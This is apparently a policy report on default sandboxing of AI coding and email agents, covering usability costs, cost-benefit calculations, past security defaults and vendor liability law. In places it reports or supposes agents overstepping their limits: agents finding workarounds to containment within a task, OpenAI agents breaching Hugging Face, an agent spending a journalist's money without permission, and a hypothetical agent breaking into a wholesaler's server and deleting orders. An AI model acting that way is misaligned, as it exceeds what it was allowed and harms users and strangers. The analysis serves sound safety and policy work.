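Benchmarks don't measure the time people spend getting a sandbox to work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. On Cursor's user forum, people complained in early 2026 that a sandboxed agent couldn't run tests or work with GitHub, two of the main things a programmer wants it to do. In later threads, users reported a sandbox that wouldn't start on a new version of macOS and one that couldn't look up web addresses. A forum collects complaints, so it shows which problems occur but not how often.

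Sandboxes can also fail to start, which forces a choice between losing work and losing protection. Besides moving Cowork's control loop out of the virtual machine, Anthropic moved out the local programs that connect Cowork to other tools, partly because virtual machine updates tended to break them. This made Cowork more reliable but left more of it uncontained. NVIDIA's guide *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may silently switch itself off, or leave secrets exposed, when it runs inside a container that lacks the features it needs.

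Containment is weaker on Windows and takes more effort to set up. Codex's stronger Windows sandbox needs an administrator's permission to set up, so OpenAI still offers a weaker version as a fallback. Someone whose employer controls the laptop may not have administrator rights and may end up with the fallback, which has a weaker network limit.

Strong isolation can weaken an employer's other defences. Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Companies asked Anthropic about this when they evaluated the product. Administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If an attacker took over an agent inside the virtual machine, the isolation would reduce the damage, but the employer might take longer to notice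 the attack.

### Engineering cost and small vendors

Building a sandbox from scratch can take a large company months. OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, and the company's account of the finished design is dated 13 May 2026 (*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). In between, the Codex team rejected three isolation tools that Windows already offered. One suited only programs whose needs are known beforehand, another ran a separate throwaway desktop and was missing from home editions of Windows, and the third would have let other untrusted programs write to the user's project folder. The team then had to replace its first prototype, and the final design needed two extra user accounts and two extra programs.

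A small vendor wouldn't have to repeat all of this. Apple and Linux supply most of the parts, and Anthropic has published its sandbox software for others to use. A user can try one of Willison's prototypes with two commands. Zed, a code editor company far smaller than OpenAI, sandboxes its agent's commands and web requests by default.

Maintenance is probably the larger burden, because operating systems change, users install new tools, and someone has to answer complaints. Custom-built components are also risky. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well across its products, but its own custom network filter failed. A rule that pushed small vendors to write their own sandboxes could therefore produce many weak ones. Reusing a well-tested component would be cheaper and safer.

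### How much harm would justify the lost time?

Suppose that an hour of a user's time is worth $60, so that a minute is worth $1, and that the user works with an agent 230 days a year. Each minute a day that containment wastes then costs $230 a year:

| Net time lost per day | Harm that containment must avert per user per year |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $19 |
| 30 seconds | $115 |
| 2 minutes | $460 |
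| 5 minutes | $1,150 |
| 15 minutes | $3,450 |

The calculation has to use net time lost because a sandbox can also save time. If a programmer answers 40 prompts a day at five seconds each, a sandbox that cuts prompts by 84% saves almost three minutes a day. If blocked commands waste almost five minutes, the net loss is two minutes a day, or $460 a year.

This leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for an answer. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, reports that agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic sat idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to reply. The person is usually doing something else meanwhile, so it would be wrong to value those hours at $60 each. But if faster results are worth anything, the sandbox saves more than three minutes.

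Suppose a serious incident with a coding agent, such as stolen cloud keys, costs the user $25,000 and other people $15,000, and that a sandbox with egress control would avert 80% of the total, or $32,000 per incident. If the sandbox costs $460 a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance of an incident is above about 1.4%, or one in 70. For a user who counts only their own losses, the threshold is 2.3%, or one in 43. If the true risk lies between those figures, that user will turn the sandbox off even though keeping it on would be better overall.

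A sandbox is much harder to justify if the agent already has a good classifier. Few prompts are left for the sandbox to save, so almost all of the five minutes lost to blocked commands is a net cost, at about $1,100 a year. If the classifier already stops 83% of incidents and the sandbox stops 80% of the rest, the sandbox averts only about 14% of the original loss. To justify its cost, the chance of an incident without either protection would have to be about 20% a year. Anthropic's choice to ship auto mode with the sandbox off looks reasonable on these numbers, but they assume that the sandbox is no better at stopping the incidents the classifier misses than any others. The leaked cloud keys suggest otherwise, and if the sandbox stopped nearly all of the worst remaining attacks, it could be worth having at a much lower risk.

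If a million programmers each lost two minutes a day to containment, it would have to avert $460 million of harm a year to make up for the lost time. Recorded losses from shipped agents are far below that. The largest figure in the incidents described earlier, Hugging Face's demand for $100 million in computing, arose from a laboratory test. If the same programmers lost only five seconds a day, containment would need to avert $19 million a year. Justifying a default that takes minutes a day therefore requires a forecast that agents will do much more damage than they have so far, but a far more modest forecast would justify one that takes seconds.

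A file sandbox would cost an email agent's user almost nothing, but it would prevent almost none of the likely harm. The relevant limits are on sending. Suppose the user must approve each new recipient, and makes 15 approvals a day at 20 seconds each. That takes five minutes a day, or $1,150 a year of the user's time. Suppose also that a bad incident, such as forwarding confidential messages, costs the user $2,000 and other people $8,000. A looser alternative would cap messages per hour and hold each one briefly so that the user could cancel it.

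| | Coding agent: sandbox with egress control | Email agent: approve each new recipient | Email agent: hourly cap and short delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net time lost per day | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Share of the loss averted | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Yearly risk needed, counting everyone's losses | 1.4% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Yearly risk needed, counting only the user's | 2.3% | 72% | 19% |

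All these inputs are invented, but the gap between the last two rows depends only on how the loss is divided between the user and others. For the coding agent, the limit seems worthwhile to the user only once the risk reaches 1.6 times the level that justifies it for society. For the email agent, the multiple is five, because most of the harm falls on people whose messages the agent can read. Users' own caution therefore protects others much less for email, where a strict limit also costs more.

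Users who are asked to approve recipients may catch far fewer than 80% of bad messages. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands, the yearly risk would have to be about 85% for the limit to break even. People are probably better at spotting a strange email address than a harmful shell command, but they may stop checking either after dozens of requests.

The right limit also depends on how many new people the user emails. Someone who emails two new people a day would spend 40 seconds a day on approvals, and the limit would be worthwhile if the yearly risk of an incident were at least about 1.9%, close to the figure for the coding agent. A salesperson who emails 100 new people a day would spend more than half an hour, so the same limit would be worthwhile only if an incident were almost certain every year.

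## What happened when other software changed its defaults?

Default containment helps only if people leave it on and it prevents harm. There is little evidence yet on whether either would happen, but vendors have switched on other protections for hundreds of millions of people, and California and the UK have required one by law. These changes mostly lasted when they caused users little trouble. It is harder to say whether they reduced harm, because few vendors published good before-and-after measurements.

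### Do people keep defaults?

Defaults usually influence what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in choices, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points on average. But the results varied widely. The default raised uptake in 46 datasets, made no clear difference in ten, and lowered it in two. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and more when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

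A vendor's security setting should do fairly well by these standards, since customers can reasonably assume that the vendor recommends it. However, *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects. It also describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. If most people would pick a sandbox when asked, a vendor could get nearly the same uptake by making them choose during setup as it would by turning the sandbox on by default.

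These choices also interrupt people less than a sandbox does. Someone enrolled in a pension plan by default can forget about it, but a programmer has a new reason to turn off a sandbox each time it blocks something.

### The Windows firewall

Windows XP came with a firewall, which blocks unwanted network connections. According to Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004), early versions left it off unless the user turned it on through a setup wizard. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July, infecting computers whose owners' only mistake was missing the update. Within days Microsoft decided to change the default, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

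Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned on a new firewall in almost all configurations. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert, warned that the update could interfere with some programs. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explained that users often ignored security features for fear that "something might break", which was one reason to switch them on for everyone.

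The best evidence that the firewall itself helped comes from a small experiment. *Automated “Bots” Overtake PCs Without Firewalls Within 4 Minutes* (2004) describes how the marketing firm Avantgarde connected six computers to the internet for two weeks on their default settings. Attackers repeatedly took over the one running XP with Service Pack 1, the first time within four minutes. They never got into the one with Service Pack 2, or into one with Service Pack 1 and a free firewall from another company. The second result is more useful because Service Pack 2 changed many things at once, while the added firewall was the only difference between the two Service Pack 1 computers.

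Larger datasets also show fewer infections with Service Pack 2, but they can't isolate the firewall's effect. Microsoft (2005) reported from an internal analysis that Service Pack 2 users were 13 to 15 times less likely to catch some of the most common malicious programs than users of earlier XP versions. *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (CRN, 2006) gives figures from Microsoft's malware-removal tool, adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows. Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of removals and the two earlier versions of XP together for 63%, so the earlier versions averaged about ten times Service Pack 2's rate. But Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report on the data, wouldn't credit Service Pack 2 alone. Its users were also more likely to have automatic updates on, and they may have been more careful.

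The Zotob worm of August 2005 shows why Braverman was right to be cautious. Naraine (2005) reported in *Zotob Worm Could Squirm on Windows XP* that the worm had caused havoc on Windows 2000 but could not attack Windows XP Service Pack 2 remotely. Service Pack 1 was also at low risk in its default configuration, even though its firewall was off, so something else must have protected those computers.

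The XP firewall blocked incoming connections but didn't restrict what programs on the computer sent out, a limitation that is especially relevant to agents. Blocking incoming worms protected the owner, and it also protected strangers because a computer that didn't catch a worm couldn't pass it on. Controlling an agent's outgoing connections protects the owner less and is more likely to interrupt their work.

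### Two-step verification at Google

Two-step verification asks for something besides a password at sign-in, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google offered it as an option for a decade, and in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began enrolling people automatically. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among them.

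Kim, who worked on account security at Google, doesn't explain what the 50% compares. The wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment, in which case a general change in attacks could account for some of the drop. 9to5Google (2022) instead reported a comparison with people who weren't enrolled. In that case, the two groups may have differed from the start, because Google began with suitably configured accounts, as HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) describes. People who had already added a recovery phone number may have been more careful, or more active and so more attractive to thieves.

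A real reduction is still very likely, since a stolen password alone no longer opens an enrolled account. Google also limited the annoyance by choosing accounts that were ready for the change. Kim doesn't say how many people later turned the setting off, which would have helped show how well the default lasted.

### Macros in Microsoft Office

Macros are small programs inside documents. Criminals had long emailed documents containing malicious macros and persuaded recipients to run them, which took one click on a button in a warning bar. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove that button. It paused the change briefly in July after complaints, then resumed it. Microsoft had separately decided to disable an older type of Excel macro.

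Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Much of this fall came before most users had the new default, so attackers were probably preparing for a change they knew was coming. A single criminal group can also sway Proofpoint's figures.

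But attackers switched to other kinds of files. Over the same months, malicious email campaigns using container files (which hold other files, like a zip archive) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, according to Proofpoint. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office relied on that mark to decide which macros to block. When an attacker put a document inside a container, the container got the mark but the document often did not. A container could also hold a shortcut that installed malicious software without any macro. Wixey reported a similar shift in data from security firm Sophos in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*.

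The two percentages don't show whether the total fell, because they start from different numbers. Macro campaigns dropped by about 48 a month. If attackers had already been running about 28 campaigns a month with containers and shortcuts, a 175% rise would have cancelled out that drop. The change still had some value, since attackers had to abandon a method that worked. But a count of blocked macros would greatly overstate how much harm the change prevented.

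### Public storage buckets at Amazon

Companies keep files in "buckets" on Amazon's S3 storage service, and some have made them public by mistake. In 2017 a researcher found personal details of about 198 million American voters in an open bucket belonging to a political data firm. This harmed third parties, because the voters had not chosen Amazon or the firm.

Amazon already made new storage buckets private by default, but one wrong setting could make them public. In 2018 it added a control that blocks public access regardless of such settings, and in April 2023 it began turning that control on for every new bucket, however the customer created it. A customer who wants a public bucket now has to turn the control off and then grant access. Existing buckets kept their settings, so the change didn't break working websites or close existing leaks.

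Amazon's default lock on storage buckets probably prevents some accidental exposures, although a public count of exposed buckets before and after the change is hard to find. Amazon had also been adding warnings for years, so any decline would be hard to attribute to the lock. The lock doesn't stop a thief with valid credentials. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, the attacker copied data on about 100 million people from storage that was never public.

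### Default passwords and the law

The closest precedent for a containment rule began with the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and other devices that appeared in 2016. Mirai tried a short list of factory usernames and passwords, such as "admin" for both, on any device it could find. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) notes that these few weak logins gave it access to hundreds of thousands of devices. Mirai's operators then used the devices to flood other people's services with traffic, and in October 2016 an attack on the internet company Dyn made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The owner of a hijacked camera might never have noticed, and so had little reason to pay for a safer one.

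California responded with SB 327, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* explains that manufacturers can satisfy its password provision by giving each device its own password or making the user set up a new login before first use. Victims can't sue under the law, and it names no specific penalties. According to Winston & Strawn's *California Passes First State Law Requiring Manufacturers to Secure Internet Connected Devices*, only public attorneys can enforce it, and companies that merely supply software don't have similar duties. Public enforcement actions are hard to find.

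The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act goes further. Since 29 April 2024, passwords on consumer devices must be unique to each product or set by the user. The UK Government's *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime* adds that manufacturers can't meet this rule with passwords that are easy to guess or simply count upwards. Manufacturers must also say how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and more for each day a breach continues.

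Many manufacturers were close to compliance before the law took effect. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the UK's technology department, found that 17 of 33 manufacturers met the password rule for all their products. Six others said the rule didn't apply to them, so the rate among the rest was 63%. The true rate was probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some stayed away for fear of revealing that they didn't comply. The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and rated 32 as at least somewhat compliant.

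Manufacturers told the researchers that the password rule was generally straightforward. They complained mainly about the law's unclear scope, the paperwork, and its coverage of stock already in the supply chain, which they might have to scrap. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) had similarly judged California's rule fairly easy to implement and easy for users to manage.

Evidence from after the law took effect is thin. The UK regulator, OPSS, says in its *Delivery Report 2025/26* that it completed more than 100 product assessments and mostly helped companies correct problems. It gives no pass rate and mentions no fines in its account of this work. Officials were still collecting businesses' views for an interim review in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), an industry notice.

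One recent study suggests that shared factory passwords have become rare on popular products. For *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) bought six of Amazon's bestselling smart devices in the Netherlands and found no factory password shared across units. The only password they found on a device itself was a printer's PIN, which was unique to that printer. Foreign laws may have contributed, since manufacturers tend to sell the same device in many countries. But many devices now connect through an online account with the manufacturer, which could have removed most shared passwords even without those laws. Six bestsellers are also weak evidence about cheap, obscure cameras.

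The same study shows that advising users can be a poor substitute for changing the default. In it, 28 people each tried to follow standard government advice to change default passwords on three of the devices. In 33 of the 84 attempts, participants found no password setting. In another 50, they found the password for an online account, which was not the default password the advice was about, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. If people can't tell whether a smart plug has a default password, warnings about an agent's settings probably won't help most users much.

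Neither law has clearly reduced attacks on strangers. Older devices remain in use, and some of Mirai's successors spread by exploiting software flaws instead of guessing passwords. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, built largely from hijacked routers and cameras, produced some of the largest floods of traffic recorded. The laws may have prevented some attacks, but nobody has shown how many.

As with agents, the harm from default passwords therefore falls on strangers, but the protection is less of a burden to the user. Containment can be burdensome enough that users who ignore strangers' losses will switch it off. A unique password is almost no burden to the owner, and nobody gains by changing it back to "admin". The password laws could let users weaken their own devices because users had so little reason to do it.

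### Two defaults that people resisted

Before Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, most people used Windows with full administrator powers, and any program they ran had those powers too. Vista removed these powers for everyday work and asked the user for approval whenever a program needed them, which many older programs did constantly. In Microsoft's data, about half of sessions in 2007 included at least one prompt, and users approved roughly nine in ten prompts, not far below the rate at which users approve Claude Code's prompts. Microsoft concluded that many people were approving out of habit.

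A Microsoft manager said in 2008 that 88% of users still had Windows Vista's prompts turned on. Studies of defaults measure how many people keep the default setting, and by that measure the prompts were a success. But a prompt doesn't protect someone who approves it without reading it.

The prompts did improve other companies' software. The same manager said that Microsoft had meant them to annoy users so that software makers would stop requiring administrator rights. Within a year, the number of programs and installers that triggered prompts fell from about 775,000 to 168,000. Windows 7 then reduced the prompts further by letting many of Microsoft's own components skip them, and researchers soon showed how a malicious program could abuse the exception. A strict default for agents might likewise irritate users for a year before toolmakers adapt, and vendors might add exceptions in the meantime.

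Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) works more like an agent's sandbox. Its policy lists the files and connections each program may use, and the operating system blocks the rest. Fedora, a version of Linux, first included it in 2004 with a policy that covered the whole system. That policy caused so many problems that Fedora shipped with SELinux switched off. Fedora turned it on in the next release with a policy that covered only a few network services, so ordinary programs ran much as before.

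Even so, administrators often disable SELinux. If someone moves a website's files to an unusual folder, SELinux may stop the web server from reading them, and the error can look like an ordinary fault. Fixing the rule takes some knowledge of SELinux, while a single command stops enforcement on the whole machine, and installation guides for other software have often told readers to run it. There are few reliable figures on how many administrators do this, but the habit is common enough that SELinux's supporters set up a website urging people to stop.

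Android phones also use SELinux, and have enforced it fully since 2014 with hardly any complaints from users. Google and the phone makers write the policy, and app developers build for a restricted system from the start. The phone's owner never sees a rule and can't easily turn enforcement off. So SELinux caused trouble on servers mostly because administrators had to make the exceptions themselves.

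### What makes a default last

Three conditions seem to matter most: few legitimate tasks break, exceptions are narrow, and the user doesn't face constant requests.

| Default | What it disrupted | How people make an exception | Interruptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP firewall | Programs that accept incoming connections | One program at a time | Few | It lasted |
| Google two-step verification | Sign-ins without the second step | Turn it off for the account | Mostly on new devices | Google kept expanding it |
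| Office macro block | Useful macros in downloaded files | Unblock a file or trust a location | No one-click choice | It lasted, but attackers moved |
| Amazon storage lock | New public buckets | Usually one bucket at a time | None in normal use | It lasted |
| Unique device passwords | Almost nothing | Rarely needed | None | Common on popular devices |
| Vista prompts | Many older programs | Approve each request | Half of sessions at first | People approved by habit |
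| SELinux on servers | Services with unusual setups | Write a rule, or stop all enforcement | Errors instead of prompts | Many administrators disabled it |

Coding agents come fairly close to meeting the first condition, since a sandbox mainly hampers them on tasks that need an unusual approach, much as SELinux mostly causes problems for people with unusual servers. An email agent that needs approval for every new recipient doesn't meet that condition for anyone who regularly writes to strangers.

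Products differ more in how they handle exceptions. Claude Code's site-by-site exceptions resemble those of the XP firewall. The network switch in Codex is closer to the SELinux command, because it opens every site unless the user adds a filter. An annoyed user will probably choose the quickest fix, so the vendor should make sure that fix removes little protection.

An agent that relies on approval prompts interrupts users the same way Vista did. A sandbox that replaces most of those prompts interrupts them less, as long as blocked commands don't lead to a stream of new requests.

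Containing an agent is only partly comparable to changing a simple setting, though, because an agent's tasks keep changing and its vendor can't settle the right limits in advance. A web server needs the same files every day, so an administrator who gets its rules right can leave them alone. Google could likewise decide in advance which accounts were ready for two-step verification.

Agents can also work around their limits, which earlier software did not do. Blaster could get in only through one flaw, and a printer with a strong password doesn't work around it. Human attackers took months to move from macros to container files, whereas the agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested found workarounds within a single task. Most such workarounds are harmless, but they mean that an agent will often find a gap in its containment without an attacker's help.

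## Could liability make vendors contain their agents without a mandate?

If vendors had to pay when an agent worked around its limits and damaged a stranger's computer, they would have a reason to contain their agents even if no law specified how. This liability could probably influence large vendors when the harm is large and traceable, but it would do much less about small losses or losses that victims never trace. Existing law also doesn't reliably impose it, and a business attacked by a stranger's agent may recover nothing.

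### Why insecure software has rarely cost its makers much

Software makers protect themselves from customers' claims mainly through licences. In the 1990s the construction company M. A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program that its maker already knew was faulty, and the bid came out about $1.95 million too low. In 2000 Washington State's supreme court upheld a licence term that limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the program.

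The vendor's licence doesn't block claims by strangers, who never accepted it, but the economic loss rule often does. Under this rule, which varies between states, people generally can't sue over carelessness that cost them money without injuring them or damaging their property. After a gas leak drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. California's supreme court rejected the claim in 2019, partly because it saw no workable limit on who else could sue. An agent that takes a shop's website offline for a day without damaging anything causes much the same kind of loss. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but not over negligent software design.

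Victims also have to prove a defect and show that it caused their loss. Every large program has flaws, so finding one doesn't prove carelessness. A person whose details have leaked from several companies can rarely show which leak led to a fraud. In an ordinary breach, the software's maker can also blame the criminal who exploited the flaw. A vendor can't do that when its agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, though it may still be able to when an attacker has hijacked the agent through prompt injection.

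Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, while strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. Haykel argues that software was protected partly because programs rarely caused harm directly, and that agents weaken this reasoning because they are built to act.

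Courts have started to move toward holding vendors liable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash that involved its Autopilot driving system, killing one bystander and injuring another. It was the first such verdict against Tesla, according to Haykel. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and the driver the rest, so a vendor may owe damages to bystanders even when its customer is mostly at fault.

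### Shavell's test

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who understands the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. Agent vendors have the session logs, know how often users turn protections off, and change their methods quickly. If a regulator had required approval prompts in July 2026, it would have locked in a safeguard that Anthropic replaced in August with one that caught many more dangerous commands. But vendors know much less about harm to outsiders, since nobody has published a count of sessions in which customers' agents caused it. This condition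 therefore favors liability, but by less than the vendors' technical expertise suggests.

Liability gives a vendor little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a vendor with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the vendor's own expected loss is only $10,000, so it would not willingly spend more than that on prevention. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could pay for most harms that one customer's agent might do, but a start-up, a hobbyist or the volunteers behind a free agent often couldn't.

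Liability's greatest weakness is that victims often won't sue. Some never notice the harm, and others, like Scott Shambaugh, can't identify who was running the agent. Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission.

In the earlier worked example, the buyer chose containment only if the vendor had to pay more than four-ninths of strangers' losses. If half of victims notice the harm, half of those trace it to a product, and half of those sue and win, the vendor pays for one-eighth of the harm, and the buyer still declines containment. Courts would have to award more than 3.5 times the actual loss to change that. American courts can award punitive damages, but they usually reserve them for conduct much worse than an ordinary mistake.

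Liability is cheaper to run than regulation for now, because few losses from shipped agents have been recorded. A lawsuit costs money only after something has gone wrong, whereas vendors must comply with a regulation, and officials must check that they do, even if no agent ever hurts anyone. The saving would shrink if harm became common, because each case could need expensive experts to reconstruct what the agent did.

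The four conditions therefore favor liability for some harms and regulation for others. Liability works well for a break-in at a large company by a rich vendor's agent, but not for thousands of small intrusions by cheap or free agents. Shavell thought using both systems was often best. He also warned against letting companies escape liability by complying with a regulation, since companies that pose unusually high risks would then have no reason to do more than the regulation requires.

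### One break-in under two legal rules

Suppose a freelance designer in California uses a coding agent that shipped with its sandbox off, and asks it to compare prices from several wholesalers. One wholesaler hides its prices behind a login. The agent looks for another way to get them, finds the wholesaler's order server at a different address, breaks in through a security flaw, and accidentally deletes a week of orders. The wholesaler spends $10,000 on repairs and loses $30,000 in sales. The designer has no savings, so the wholesaler sues the vendor.

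In a negligence claim, the wholesaler has to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. American judges often explain this with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the worked example, containment cost 10 and prevented 15 in expected harm, so leaving it off was careless. The 15 is probably the right figure because the vendor could harm the user as well as strangers. If a court counted only the strangers' losses of 9, the vendor would win. The vendor could also reply that some of its rivals ship with the sandbox off. That would help its case but not settle it, because Hand had held in an earlier case that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

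The wholesaler must next show that containment would have prevented the loss. A sandbox with egress control would have blocked the agent's connection to the order server, because the task gave the agent no reason to go there. But if the agent had broken in through the public website, which the designer had asked it to visit, the sandbox would have allowed the connection. A claim based on the missing sandbox would then fail because the vendor's default, though just as lax, would not have caused the loss.

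How much the wholesaler can recover also depends on which losses count. Courts have disagreed about whether data is property. If the court treats the deleted orders as damaged property, the wholesaler can probably recover the $10,000 and has a reasonable claim to the lost sales that followed. If the agent had overloaded the server and stopped customers from placing orders, without deleting anything, the economic loss rule might prevent the wholesaler from recovering anything.

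Under strict product liability, the wholesaler doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, but it does have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. California's version then helps the wholesaler in two ways. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers, because bystanders have even less chance to inspect the product. And once a victim shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The vendor would have to produce its own evidence on how much work the sandbox disrupts, which outsiders lack. Haykel proposes a similar rule for AI more widely. If a victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise.

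A stricter rule applies to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, where the operator must pay for any damage no matter how careful it was. Under that rule, the vendor would owe the wholesaler even if the sandbox had been on. The rule would give vendors the widest choice of precautions, including better training or not offering risky features. A court is unlikely to apply it to an agent that compares prices, but might be more receptive if someone had set the agent up to hack.

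Haykel says the rules for victims who are partly at fault are another obstacle. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who bears even 1% of the blame generally recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery when the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. These rules are a serious problem for users, who chose the agent and gave it access. They matter less for strangers, who usually did neither, but the wholesaler could still lose in Virginia if it had ignored a warning to fix the flaw in its server.

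The designer's inability to pay also matters. If a jury assigned the vendor a third of the blame, as in the Tesla case, some states would make the vendor pay only a third of the damages. California lets the victim collect all economic losses from any defendant who shares the blame, so the vendor would owe all of those losses and could try to recover the amount above its share from the designer.

### Is an opt-in sandbox a defect or a defence?

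The vendor in this example shipped a sandbox but left it off, which the wholesaler would use as evidence of a defect. To prove that a design is defective, a victim in most states has to identify a reasonable alternative, which often means paying an expert to show that one could be built. Here the vendor has already built the alternative, given it to customers, and probably explained in its documentation why using it is safer.

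The vendor would reply that the designer could have turned the sandbox on. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus then injured one of its drivers. The court said a manufacturer isn't liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if three conditions hold: the buyer knows the product well and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own use. The defence worked against the driver even though her employer had made the choice.

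The New Jersey Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a case about a factory press sold without a guard. The manufacturer argued that buyers customarily added their own guards, but the court refused to let such an important protection depend on what each buyer happened to do.

If courts applied the New York conditions to agents, an opt-in sandbox would more likely be a defence when the buyer is a well-informed business, and evidence of a defect when the buyer is an ordinary individual. An employer whose security team reads the documentation and decides against the sandbox resembles the bus company. A freelancer who has never heard of the setting doesn't, nor does an office worker who couldn't judge the risk even after reading about it. GitHub Copilot lets employers require the sandbox, while individuals start without it. That arrangement would probably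 be easier to defend when the customer is a business.

The defence is also more convincing against the person who declined the protection than against a stranger. *Scarangella* extended it to a driver who had not made that choice but worked for the company that had. The wholesaler did not have even that connection to the decision.

Liability could perversely discourage vendors from building optional protections if courts used those protections as evidence against them. But leaving them out would be unlikely to spare a vendor such evidence, since a victim could point to a rival's sandbox instead. American federal courts also don't let a victim prove a defect by showing that the company improved its product after the accident, so a vendor that turns its sandbox on after an incident doesn't thereby admit fault.

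### Can a vendor blame the agent?

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else shares the blame. In the wholesaler's case, the vendor couldn't escape the claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the designer should have turned the sandbox on.

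On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The group cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants a court order against further attacks (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts when no employee intended the attack. Knowledge would be even harder to prove against a vendor whose customer was running the agent.

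In 2024 a Canadian tribunal reached a result like AB 316's without a special law, holding Air Canada responsible for its customer service chatbot's wrong advice about a discounted fare. The case was simpler than one between strangers because Air Canada had deployed the chatbot and the customer had relied on the airline's website. It still suggests that courts won't readily treat software as a separate party responsible for its own errors.

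Legal scholars have also asked whether agency law can help. It governs people who act on behalf of others, and often makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. By analogy, a deployer would pay for its AI agent's wrongs. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including how much discretion the user has given them. Kolt's example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off-limits, just as the designer never told the agent not to break into a server.

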